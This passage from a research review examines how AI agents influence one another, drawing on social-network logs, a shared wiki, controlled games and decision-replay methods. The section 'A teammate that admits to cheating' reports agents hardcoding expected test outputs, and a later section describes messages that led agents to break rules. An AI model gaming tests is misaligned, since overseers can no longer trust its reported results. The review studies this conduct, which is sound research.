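Logs from AI-agent social networks suggest that agents often echo text they have just read, but contain little evidence that contact with other agents changes what an agent writes days later. None of the public logs is complete enough to map which agents influence which others. All the studies are observational, so shared topics, models or human operators could explain part of each result.

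### Later posts on Moltbook

On Moltbook, commenting on a post does not seem to make an agent's later posts more similar to it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before a comment with the 20 it wrote afterwards, using language-model embeddings to measure how similar in meaning the agent's posts were to the one it had commented on. The changes in similarity centred on zero and largely overlapped with the changes for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

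The overlap is evidence against opposing effects that cancel out. If some agents imitated the posts they commented on and others reacted against them, the average change could be zero, but the changes would be more spread out than in the comparison group.

The result applies only to very active accounts, because an agent needs at least 40 posts to supply both windows. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) found that, among 39,924 Moltbook users, the median user had written two posts and 95% had written no more than about 21. Some prolific accounts may also be following a script. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), Gautam, Olstad and colleagues report that 14.3% of posts shared a title with another post by the same agent. Agents may also have read the random posts in the comparison group without commenting on them, so the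 study tests the effect of commenting and provides less evidence about reading.

Researchers disagree about whether agents respond to votes. Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and checked whether the next ten moved towards the highest-scoring posts and away from the lowest-scoring ones. The shift was no larger than when they shuffled the scores at random. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a large change after upvotes in data on 148,335 agents. Of the 9,214 agents suitable for the comparison, 71% wrote posts less similar to their profile description after their most upvoted post than before it. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

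However, Feng and colleagues had no comparison group for this result, and agents drift away from their profiles anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average of similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. The shuffled comparison better tests whether agents respond to votes, because ordinary drift affects both sides of it.

### Hostility and mood within threads

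Replies resemble what they reply to. Feng and colleagues had a language model label posts and comments as hostile if they were openly antagonistic towards another agent. Hostile comments made up 13.7% of comments under hostile posts and 3.6% of those under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% when it was not.

The comparison threads may have been about different subjects. On 9 February 2026, posts from a token-trading scheme made up 96% of all posts in the dataset, and agents in other forums complained about the spam. Such spam could make both a post and its comments hostile. Under the bound used in the earlier example of hidden similarity, a subject could explain the whole 3.8-fold difference between hostile and other posts only if it made hostile comments about seven times as likely and was about seven times as common among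 hostile posts as among others. That seems possible for a rare behaviour concentrated in a few disputes, but the subject more likely explains only part of the difference.

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) studied the tone of 2,894,804 Moltbook posts and 1,479,965 comments. Replies were negative 29.7% of the time after negative text, 17.4% after neutral text and 11.3% after positive text. When the researchers shuffled the replies' labels, the rate after negative text fell to 19.6%.

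Most replies to negative text were not negative, and 53.4% were neutral. Ben Chaabane and colleagues conclude that the network dampens negativity, but 55.6% of replies to neutral text were also neutral, so this may only show how agents usually write. The ten-point gap between the real and shuffled replies matters more for studying influence. Shuffling also separates replies from their subjects, so the gap could come from influence, shared subjects or both.

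Daily averages provide no good evidence that mood spread from one day to the next, but they do not rule it out. The average tone of a day's posts correlated at 0.550 with the tone of that day's comments and at 0.540 with the tone of the next day's. Ben chaabane and colleagues had expected the second correlation to be larger if mood spread over time. But influence that faded overnight would make it smaller, and if the platform's mood changed slowly for some outside reason, the two correlations would be similar without any influence.

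### Forums that develop their own language

Posts in some specialised Moltbook forums have become more alike, which could suggest that agents adapt to their neighbours. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked 42 forums for 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more similar in 12 and significantly less similar in eight, while the platform as a whole became more diverse.

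Li, Han and colleagues argue that forums attract and keep compatible agents. When they repeated the analysis using only agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks, none of the forums that had converged overall showed significant convergence. Newcomers' first posts already resembled their forum's typical content, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other forum. Agents whose posts were closer to their forum's typical content also stayed slightly longer, for 3.69 weeks instead of 3.40.

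This is good evidence against slow adaptation, but not against quick copying. An agent may read a forum's recent posts before writing its first one, which could then match the forum because the agent copied them. Li, Han and colleagues tested whether profile descriptions explained the match and found that they accounted for only 5.6% of the variation. They take this as a sign that attraction goes beyond declared interests. But immediate copying would produce the same result, as would instructions that send an agent to a forum and tell it what to write there. The dataset does not include the agents' instructions.

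### Copying on a public wiki

Between late May and late June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing edited a small public wiki from inside their sandboxes (restricted test environments) to pass one another questions and answers. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 5,929 edits under 1,201 usernames. Each agent could look only at the page it was editing and a feed of recent edits, so the researchers could reconstruct what it could have seen before it wrote.

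The agents chose options about as often as those options appeared in what they could see. A page that took up a fifth of the last 100 lines in the feed received about a fifth of the choices. If "Scout" appeared in 20% of the last 30 usernames, about 20% of newcomers used it in theirs.

Such a match can also occur without copying. In the data, the overall rates of the eight most common username parts ranged from 36% for "Open" to 8% for "Sep". If each agent had chosen parts independently at these rates, popular parts would still be common in both recent and new names. A line fitted to all eight would have a slope of about 0.67, compared with 1 for perfect proportional copying.

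The last thirty names predicted a newcomer's choice with a coefficient of 0.83, and the thirty before them with a coefficient of only 0.19. Fixed tastes can't explain the whole pattern, because they would make older names predict the choice as well as recent ones do. A common cause that changes quickly could still explain it. Agents with the same task started at about the same time, and "OECD" may have become popular in usernames on 20 June because that day's tasks used OECD statistics.

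The agents' wording is stronger evidence of copying. De Marzo and colleagues examined 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "relay" and "bridge". In 348 cases, one form was more common on the page and the other was more common in recent uses across the wiki. The agent used the page's form in 72% of these cases. When an agent had previously used one of two near-synonyms but the page mostly used the other, the agent switched to the page's word 77% of the time. A fixed habit can't explain these switches, and an agent's task gives it no obvious reason to prefer "bridge" to "relay". But the log doesn't record what the agents read, so De Marzo and colleagues say only that the page's wording predicts the agent's.

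### Gendered writing on Chirper

*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* looks for influence over weeks in a network where the researchers know who follows whom. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri collected a year of data from Chirper and kept about 20,000 English-language agents. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score each agent's weekly posts from 0 for stereotypically masculine writing to 100 for stereotypically feminine writing. In a test on tweets by people, the scores matched the author's recorded gender 84% of the time.

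They then estimated the equation

$$\Delta X_{it}=\varphi X_{i,t-1}+\gamma\,\bar X_{N(i),t-1}+\alpha_i+\tau_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where $\Delta X_{it}$ is the change in agent $i$'s score from week $t-1$ to week $t$, and $\bar X_{N(i),t-1}$ is the previous week's average score among the accounts it follows. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures influence. The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\tau_t$ give each agent and each week its own baseline, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise.

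In an ordinary regression, a trend shared by connected agents could look like influence. The researchers therefore also used the friends-of-friends approach that Zenou describes. It requires an instrument, a variable that should affect an agent only through the accounts it follows. They used the average score of the accounts that those accounts follow, excluding any the agent also follows directly. They first predicted the followed accounts' average from this instrument, then estimated $\gamma$ using only the predicted part.

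| Weeks | Influence, ordinary regression | Influence, with instrument | Strength of instrument (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.03* | −0.07 | 809 |
| 9–16 | −0.02* | −0.79 | 6.8 |
| 17–24 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 48 |
| 25–32 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1,395 |
| 33–40 | 0.02* | 0.07* | 6,287 |
| 41–48 | 0.05* | 0.25* | 975 |
| 49–52 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 29 |

Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 1% level. The variables are in standard deviations, so the estimate of 0.25 means that when the followed accounts' average is one standard deviation higher, the agent's weekly change tends to be a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Both regressions show positive influence only in weeks 33 to 48.

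#### Is the instrument credible?

The instrument predicts the followed accounts' scores well in those weeks. By a common rule of thumb, an F statistic below 10 suggests a weak instrument, and the statistic is below 10 only in weeks 9 to 16. But a high F statistic does not show that the instrument affects the agent only through the accounts it follows, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

An agent on Chirper can encounter accounts it doesn't follow. The platform gives each agent a short list of possible actions, such as posts to like or accounts to follow, usually drawn from recent activity. Posts by accounts two steps away in the follow network could therefore influence the agent directly.

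Shared subjects are another problem. If a sports tournament interests a whole cluster of agents, an agent, the accounts it follows and the accounts those follow may all change what they write about at the same time. Neither the agent baselines nor the week baselines would remove this effect, as in the earlier example of the new web framework.

Even a small direct association can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a one-unit rise in the instrument is associated with a rise of only 0.2 in the followed accounts' average and, because of a shared subject, a rise of 0.05 in the agent's weekly change. Dividing the second number by the first gives an estimated influence of 0.25, even though the followed accounts have no influence on the agent.

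Changes to the underlying models could have a similar effect if they reached some clusters before others. Chirper used many model variants, which the study describes unclearly. It lists Claude 3.7 as the main model at the time, but Anthropic released that model in February 2025, ten months after the period covered by the data.

The larger instrumented estimates could still be closer to the truth. A week's posts give only a noisy measure of an agent's style, and noise in the followed accounts' average pushes the ordinary estimate towards zero. An instrument corrects this if its own noise is independent. The data can't show whether the increase from 0.05 to 0.25 comes from that correction or from a shared trend. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that connected agents' writing changed together late in the year, but weak evidence of how much one agent influenced another.

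### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. A comparison of whole posts can miss a small change in wording. An agent that switches from "relay" to "bridge" after reading a page has copied a choice, but the overall meaning of its text has hardly changed. The wiki study would detect this switch, but Li, Li and Zhou's method probably would not.

The time between exposure and response also differs. When an agent replies in a thread, the earlier text is normally in its prompt. Twenty posts later, that text can affect the agent only if something has preserved it, such as notes or a later conversation. The Moltbook studies disagree about whether the agents have such a memory. Li, Li and Zhou list it as a feature of the platform, but Li, Han and colleagues say the agents don't appear to have explicit autobiographical memory. If most agents forget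 a thread when it ends, one would expect strong echoes within threads and no change in later posts.

A reply also gives better evidence of exposure than most other records. On Moltbook, an agent that reads a post without replying leaves no trace of having read it. Sodano and colleagues built a network from comments, in which an account can become central by commenting heavily. One account wrote 120,969 comments, but this does not show whether any other agent changed its behaviour. Research on what agents read is scarce, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports no known earlier work on how AI agents consume recommended content.

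### How well the datasets fit the two-channel method

None of the public datasets meets all the requirements of Kashaev and colleagues. The main ones are repeated choices by the same agents from one menu and a record of every agent's current choice at the time of each decision.

| Dataset | Useful for the method | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook archive (Gautam and colleagues) | Named agents, exact times, the forum chosen for each post | What agents read, individual votes, follow links, many comments |
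| MoltNet (Feng and colleagues) | Histories from ten sources, including changes in scores | What agents read, repeated changes of forum by most agents |
| Chirper | A year of posts and follow events by the same agents | The lists of possible actions that agents saw, any unfollowing |
| Wiki (De Marzo and colleagues) | Every edit, and what each agent could have seen | What agents actually read, long records for each agent |

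On Moltbook, the forum an agent posts in is the most natural choice to study, because the options form a list and the archive records each post's forum. But 85.6% of the agents in MoltNet took part in only one forum, so their choice never varied. Most agents also made far too few decisions for reliable inference. In Sodano and colleagues' data, 99% of users had written no more than about 81 posts and 275 comments, whereas the earlier simulation produced a false link in a third of logs even with 800 decisions per agent.

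Gaps in the Moltbook archive would cause further errors. The archive contains comments for only 23.8% of the posts that received any, so an analyst would often have an incomplete record of what other agents had just done. A separate collection, described in *Form Without Function* (2026), has 6.7 million comments from 40 days, more than five times as many as the archive has from 78 days. It is also incomplete, because Moltbook's interface doesn't return every comment in a deep thread. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) notes that, without records of when the platform was running, analysts can't fully distinguish a gap in the archived comments from a period when agents wrote almost nothing.

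Gautam and colleagues withhold the list of who follows whom because it might reveal which agents have the same human operator. An analyst could have used that information to check whether a shared operator explains agents' similar choices.

Chirper agents chose from short lists of possible actions, which suit the method better than free text does. But the researchers collected only the resulting follows and posts, not the lists. They also observed no unfollowing, so each follow is a one-time action, which the method handles poorly.

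The wiki comes closest because its record shows what each agent could have seen. Its agents made only about five edits each, so an analyst would have to pool them and assume that they all chose in the same way. Such an analysis could test De Marzo and colleagues' model of page choice, in which an agent either creates a page or picks a line at random from the last 100 in the feed. If a page already has $k$ lines in the feed, another edit to it multiplies its chance of being picked by $(k+1)/k$. This factor is the same whichever *other* page a third agent has just edited, as long as the edits don't push any of the first page's lines out of the feed. In that case, the model predicts a double difference of zero, as it would be for a consideration-only peer. The analysis would show how agents respond to the feed, but it could not map lasting links between them because half of the agents made all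 their edits within about two hours.

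## What do experiments with known links show, and how can they check an inferred map?

In experiments where researchers decide which agents can see or hear one another, agents usually respond to their peers, but some models respond strongly and others not at all. Researchers know the links in these experiments in advance, unlike those in the public logs, so an analyst can test whether a method recovers the known links.

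### Ten agents that see only past actions

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six group games. Each game lasted twenty rounds, and the agents couldn't send messages. By default, an agent saw its own past and an anonymous summary of the group's last round, such as whether the sum of everyone's guesses was too high. After the first round, the researchers added up to 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. They ran 1,080 episodes, or complete games, and estimated this equation for each of the six:

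$$\Delta a_i^t=\alpha+b_{\text{obs}}\,\bar a_{\text{obs}}^{\,t-1}+b_{\text{non}}\,\bar a_{\text{non}}^{\,t-1}+b_{\text{own}}\,a_i^{t-1}+\varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta a_i^t$ is the change in agent $i$'s action since the previous round, and $a_i^{t-1}$ is its previous action. One average is over the previous actions of the agents that agent $i$ observed, and the other is over those of the agents it didn't observe. The estimates come from the 156 episodes per game that had some but not all of the 90 possible links.

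| Game | What each agent chooses | Response to observed peers | Response to unobserved agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Stag, which pays only if all ten choose it, or hare | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| Sum-guessing | A number, so that the group's total hits a hidden target | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Threshold public goods | A contribution to a project that pays only once it has enough | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Public goods | A contribution to a shared pool | 0.38 | about −0.01 |
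| Bandit | A known reward, or a fee to try an unknown one | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Congestion | A bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than 70% go, or home | −0.10 | −0.46 |

In the stag hunt, an agent was 66 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the peers it observed had just done so than if none had. In sum-guessing, an agent's next guess was 4.9 higher when its observed peers' average was ten higher. The agents were identical and didn't choose whom to observe, so homophily can't explain these results. The estimate of 0.14 for unobserved agents in sum-guessing could reflect a common cause, since all agents get the same feedback about the total and may adjust in the same direction.

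In the congestion game, the choices of unobserved agents predict an agent's behaviour because every agent learns how many went to the bar. If many unobserved agents went last time, the bar was probably crowded, and the agent tends to stay at home. By the behavioural definition, every agent in this game is a peer of every other, whether or not a link connects them.

Ilami and Heydari interpret the −0.10 as avoidance of observed peers, but the attendance figure also counts those peers. With 40 links, an agent observes four others on average and doesn't observe five. Each unobserved agent that goes to the bar lowers the agent's chance of going by about 9 percentage points ($0.46/5$), while each observed one lowers it by only 2.5 points ($0.10/4$). This calculation is rough because the estimates pool networks of different sizes, but it suggests that seeing a peer go encourages an agent to follow,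 which offsets most of the deterrent effect of the attendance figure.

### A teammate that admits to cheating

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) randomly assigned agents a teammate that cheated, behaved honestly or stayed silent. They ran 420 teams, each with three agents built on the same model. Every agent had a coding task with five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so an honest solution couldn't pass them all. They also told each agent in the prompt that its last three attempts had failed.

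Once all three agents had run their tests, a scripted fourth member either stayed silent or posted a deviant or honest message to the team chat. In the deviant message, it said it had written the expected answer into its code and that "everyone does it". In the honest message, it said it had left the test failing and explained why in its report. Overall, 62.9% of agents cheated with a silent teammate, 66.2% with a deviant one and 55.7% with an honest one. Both differences from silence were statistically significant.

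| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, honest teammate | Cheated, deviant teammate | Read the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95.8% |
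| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |

Although the overall differences were small, the effect on DeepSeek was very large. Qwen's differences were in the same directions, but neither was significant on its own.

If a model always or never cheats, whatever its teammate does, step 1 finds no influence. But 60 agents per condition are too few to rule out a small effect. If a deviant message made 5% of Claude agents cheat, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 60 did.

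The same lack of variation can have different causes. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the message. In 86% of cases, its code already contained the expected answer at the first test run, and it submitted as soon as the tests passed, so the experiment doesn't test how it would respond to an earlier message. The Claude models usually read the deviant message and then mentioned the teammate's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports. The message affected what they wrote, but a log that recorded only whether they cheated would not show this effect.

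Ozer and colleagues conclude that peers mattered only for models that had not yet decided. That doesn't explain Gemini's results. Gemini had cheated by the first test run in only 3.3% of cases, but nearly all its agents read the message, and nearly all eventually cheated even when the message was honest.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the messages changed which options agents considered, which they preferred, or both. The deviant message describes a way to cheat, which could bring that option to an agent's attention, and presents it as normal, which could make it more acceptable. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal practice after a deviant message, compared with 3.4% after silence, which suggests at least some effect on preferences. The honest message may have led agents to consider an option they had overlooked, leaving the test failing and saying so.

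### Reversing who listens

Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, connected two identical copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than those behind current agents. The copies generated text for 200 rounds with neither, only one, or both receiving the other's output. A program sorted each output into failed generation, a category the researchers call D, or anything else.

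At the less random of two settings, D made up about 25% of a copy's output when it listened to the other copy and about 4% when it didn't. When only one copy listened, its share of D was higher than the other's, by 24 percentage points if the second copy listened and by 17 if the first did. With no contact, the shares differed by half a point.

When both copies listened, the difference between them was again close to zero, because both had changed. To detect this mutual influence, an analyst has to compare them with copies that had no contact, not just with each other.

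The listener also didn't imitate the sender, which hardly ever produced D. The peer-effect method needs the sender's recorded choice to vary, so if the log contained only the three categories, step 1 could have almost nothing to compare and miss a strong link. Message order may matter too. In one example, the researchers got different replies when they reversed the order of the same five messages.

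Messages recorded in advance from a third copy raised the listener's share of D to 22 points above the sender's, about the same as the 21 points for live messages. The effect therefore did not require the listener to reply to the sender, which is encouraging for tests that replay old messages.

### Testing a method on known links

To validate a recovery method, an analyst gives it the choices from an experiment but not the links, then compares the resulting map with the true network. Suppose ten agents have 20 real links out of 90 possible ones, and the method reports 25 links, of which 16 are real. It has missed four of the 20 real links (20%) and reported nine of the 70 absent ones (13%). Those nine false links make up 36% of the map, and this error rate matters most to an operator who plans to act on the map.

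Ilami and Heydari's episodes are too short for this, at twenty rounds each. A log with 800 decisions from each of ten agents would take 8,000 model calls. Their whole project used about 216,000 calls, enough for 27 such logs.

The list of links that researchers set up is an imperfect check on an inferred map. Like the exposure graph of Liu and colleagues, it shows only where influence is possible, so a link that the method appears to miss may be one that the agent ignored. In the congestion game, an inferred link between agents that don't observe each other would count as false even though the influence is real. An analyst can avoid both problems by starting with scripted agents, such as one that copies a particular peer in half its decisions. Varying that share would also show how weak a link the method can detect.

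*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a check of this kind for a different method, on simulated agents that learn from rewards. The method found 593 of 600 connected pairs. However, according to the paper, the connected agents also received the same public signal, so a test that detected only this common input would have scored just as well. The test logs should therefore include agents that share a price feed but do not influence one another. The logs should also resemble those from the deployment in their models, menu and length.

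Researchers have done little to check inferred influence maps against known links for agents built on language models. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, even recovering who communicates with whom from such agents' logs remains underexplored.

### Randomising what agents see

Nobody knows the true links in a deployment, but an operator can test the inferred ones by intervening. Each intervention replaces an assumption the method would otherwise need.

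| Intervention | Assumption it replaces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide randomly selected peers' choices | Nothing else changes along with a peer's choice | Agents sometimes lack useful information |
| Replay a decision with one peer's choice altered | The same, and every combination of choices that the tests need recurs in the log | Model calls, saved inputs and simulated tools |
| Remove an option from randomly selected decisions | A consideration-only peer can stand in for a change of menu | Agents sometimes can't pick the best option |

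To randomise visibility, the system would decide by chance, before each of Agent 1's decisions and separately for each peer, whether the supplier page shows that peer's current choice. Among decisions made while Agent 2 was on supplier 1, the analyst then compares those where Agent 1 could see this with those where it couldn't. A price cut that moves both agents affects the two groups equally. In the earlier example of good and bad spells, the first agent would pick supplier 1 with probability 0.68 in both groups, so the false link would disappear.

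If seeing the peer's choice raises the probability from 20% to 30%, an analyst needs about 290 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If Agent 2 is on supplier 1 a quarter of the time, the analyst needs about 2,300 decisions in all. The same decisions can also be used to test every other peer's influence, because the system hides each peer's choice independently.

The test for channels also works with "shown" and "hidden" in place of "on the supplier" and "on the default". It still relies on the model's assumptions about how consideration sets form, so a shortlist with a fixed number of places could produce the wrong label.

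Seeing others' past actions can help or hurt a group, depending on the game. In Ilami and Heydari's sum-guessing game, groups that could see everyone's past actions came closer to the target than groups that saw none. In the public goods game, full visibility cut the group's total payoff from 9,299 to 5,514 because agents copied one another's low contributions.

The operator should change only one thing at a time. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) reports 448 trials on a simulated social platform, where agents' wording converged when they saw a feed ranked by their peers' votes. As the paper notes, this comparison changed both the posts and the ranking, so it can't isolate the effect of ranking. When the number of hostile posts was held fixed, posts from four sources didn't reliably shift agents' opinions more than posts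 from one source did.

A further control can separate the effect of a peer's choice from that of the information that comes with it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) compared agents that saw no other answers, agents that saw other answers as anonymous text, and agents that saw other answers as the views of named people. A purchasing system could likewise sometimes mention supplier 1 without saying that a colleague uses it. If the mention alone had the same effect, the agent would probably not be responding to the colleague's choice.

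A peer hidden on one page can still influence an agent by other routes, such as the attendance figure in the congestion game. The operator must also check that agents read the page. In a pilot by Ozer and colleagues, a notice about the teammate's message arrived too late for the Claude and GPT agents, and none of those 36 agents read it.

### Replaying a decision

A replay starts from a saved copy of everything an agent had available before a decision. The operator changes the record of one peer's choice, has the agent decide again many times, and compares the results with those from replays of the unaltered copy.

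Altered replays need to be compared with unaltered ones, because comparing them only with the original log would make random variation in a model's answers look like influence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, replayed parts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies, after rewording one speaker's messages. Even when they changed nothing, 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of the actions at night differed from the original game, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The largest effect of the rewording was about four percentage points, and no effect on votes or night actions remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

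*ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures, runs five continuations with an altered action and five with the original one. So few runs can detect only large effects. If success and failure are equally likely, the two groups' success rates would typically differ by about 30 percentage points by chance.

Operators can reduce the noise by running the model themselves. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) found that a local model with a fixed random seed repeats its output exactly, while hosted models vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) replays a model with an edited prompt but the same random draws, so fewer of the differences in output come from chance.

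In the purchasing example, about 30 replays with Agent 2 on the default and 30 with it on supplier 1 would detect its effect on Agent 1 80% of the time. The double difference that shows Agent 3's effect on preferences would require about 1,600 replays of each of four combinations, or 6,400 model calls. Using the ordinary log required roughly 16,500 decisions per agent. The operator can also replay combinations that are rare in the log, such as 48 other agents all on the default. The replays should start from many different logged decisions, because a peer's effect may depend on the prices or the task at the time.

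Replayed agents must not place real orders. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones instead. An operator would have to build a simulated tool for each supplier's ordering system.

### What replay misses

A replay that changes one peer at a time can miss influence when several peers have the same effect. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, tested conversations in which messages led an agent to break a rule. When either of two messages alone was enough, removing the more important one reduced the violation rate only from 99% to 81%. With three such messages, removing one left the rate at 99%, but removing the set that Chidichimo's method selected reduced it to 10%. When agents wrote their own messages, this kind of redundancy accounted for 61% of the violations that Chidichimo analysed. An operator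 should therefore also alter the choices of several peers together.

Replay can miss influence that has already reached the agent's notes. If Agent 2 adopted supplier 1 last month and Agent 1 wrote a favourable note about it, changing Agent 2's current choice leaves the note in place. To remove the note as well, the operator would have to work out what Agent 1 would have written instead.

The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol should start before the agent decides whether to check the chat. If the operator instead inserts a peer's message directly into the prompt, an agent that would never have opened the message now reads it, and the replay might show an influence that doesn't exist in practice. Similarly, if a search tool ranks suppliers by how many colleagues use them, the operator must run the search again with the altered choice.

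Replay also leaves out other agents' reactions unless the operator reruns them too. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's past replies but keeps the user's later messages unchanged, although a real user might have responded differently. This works for finding direct links, which are defined with everyone else's choices held fixed, but it doesn't show how a change would spread through a group. If the whole group continues instead, every later random step also changes, as Shah explains, so an early step can seem to matter when it doesn't. An operator who wants direct links should stop the replay at the agent's next choice.

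### Changing the menu

An operator can test step 5, in which Kashaev and colleagues predict choices from a shorter menu, by removing an option. Without supplier 2, Agent 1 should pick supplier 1 in 23.8% of decisions instead of 20.9%. A clearly different result would mean that Agent 2 isn't a consideration-only peer, that suppliers don't enter the consideration set independently, or that a shorter menu changes how the agent decides. A matching result is weaker evidence that these assumptions hold, because the calculation also gave the right answer in the earlier example of a one-place shortlist, where suppliers don't enter independently.

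Removing supplier 2 from the menu would also show whether Agent 4, which has no peers, often overlooks suppliers or always considers them all. Agent 4 would be expected to choose supplier 1 in 23.8% of decisions in the first case and 26.4% in the second, and telling the two apart would take about 2,100 decisions with the shorter menu.

The model also implies a test of whether a peer affects preferences, and the test needs only one peer. If a peer affects only consideration, its adoption of supplier 1 multiplies the probability of choosing supplier 1 by the same factor whether or not supplier 2 is available. Agent 2's adoption triples Agent 1's probability of choosing supplier 1 with either menu. Agent 3's adoption multiplies it by 3.39 with the full menu and by 3.11 without supplier 2, which shows that Agent 3 affects Agent 1's preferences. This test could show whether Agent 1 affects Agent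 2's preferences, which step 2 can't do because Agent 2 has no other peer. But the difference between the factors is small, so the test would need about 35,000 decisions for a peer like Agent 3. That makes it more practical with replays than with live purchases.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of the ten documents that a search returned, replays the agent from that point with the remaining nine, and repeats this for every document and every search. In a live system, a search that always returns ten results would replace the missing document, so removing a supplier from a saved list of results may not have the same effect as removing it from the catalogue.

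## How do other methods infer influence from the same logs?

Four other families of methods can infer an influence map from logs, or use a known map to predict what agents will do. Some need less data than the two-channel method of Kashaev and colleagues, but none of them tests whether a peer changes what an agent considers or how it picks. The table shows what an analyst could learn from each about Agent 1 in the purchasing example, whose peers are Agents 2 and 3.

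| Method | Data it needs | What it could show about Agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear panel model | A numerical outcome and an outside characteristic for each agent, over many periods | A weight for each peer |
| Transfer entropy | A long sequence of choices or messages | How much each agent's past helps to predict Agent 1's next choice |
| Statistical-physics model | Rounds of choices, and usually a known network | A forecast of its next choice |
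| Trace-reading graph | The full text of one run | Whose work it seems to have reused in that run |
| Two-channel model | A long record of choices from one menu | That Agent 2 affects only consideration and Agent 3 affects both channels |

### Linear models with an unknown network

The reflection problem is at its worst when everyone in a group responds to the same average. de Paula, Rasul and Souza (2023), in *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data*, prove that an analyst can recover an unknown network if agents have different peers and the analyst also observes something outside the network that affects each agent. Their basic model is

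$$y_{it}=\rho\sum_j W_{ij}\,y_{jt}+\beta x_{it}+\gamma\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_{jt}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

For the purchasing agents, $y_{it}$ could be the number of orders agent $i$ places with supplier 1 on day $t$, and $x_{it}$ the discount its department gets from that supplier that day. $W_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. The coefficient $\rho$ measures the response to peers' orders, $\gamma$ the response to peers' discounts, and $\beta$ the response to the agent's own discount.

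The analyst can infer the network from the discounts. If Agent 3's discount rises and Agent 1 then orders more, Agent 3 must have influenced Agent 1, either directly or through Agent 2. To separate direct from indirect influence, the analyst estimates how every agent's orders respond to every agent's discount. With four agents, this gives 16 numbers, which the analyst uses to work out 12 weights and three coefficients.

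An example from de Paula and colleagues shows how the calculation works. Recast for three purchasing agents, J, K and L, the responses to a one-unit rise in a discount are:

| | J's discount rises | K's discount rises | L's discount rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in J's orders | 0.604 | 0.681 | 0 |
| Change in K's orders | 0.681 | 0.604 | 0 |
| Change in L's orders | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |

L has no links, so its response of 0.4 is the direct effect $\beta$. When J's discount rises, J's orders rise by 0.604. The extra 0.204 must come back through K, whose orders rise by 0.681, so $\rho=0.204/0.681\approx0.3$. When K's discount rises instead, J's orders rise by 0.681. K's extra orders account for $0.3\times0.604\approx0.181$ of that increase, and the remaining 0.5 is $\gamma$.

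The calculation works because L differs from J and K. If three agents all gave one another equal weight, the responses would not determine the network. The theorem requires at least two agents to differ in how strongly influence returns to them through mutual links. The purchasing example meets this condition because Agent 1 has mutual links with Agents 2 and 3, while Agent 4 has none. Only one network fits if agents respond positively to their peers, but the proof may leave two candidates if they avoid what their peers buy.

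#### What the outside characteristic buys

A hidden price cut that affects every agent doesn't bias this method if it is unrelated to the discounts. An operator could ensure this by assigning the discounts at random. By contrast, methods that compare only choices would mistake the agents' shared reaction to the price cut for influence.

A common shock that *is* related to the discounts is harder to remove. Subtracting the group average each day works only if every agent has peers whose weights add up to one. Agent 4 has no peers, so it gets no feedback. With $\rho=0.3$, a shock that raises Agent 4's orders by 1 raises the orders of an agent in a fully connected group by $1/(1-0.3)\approx1.43$, so subtracting the average leaves part of the shock behind.

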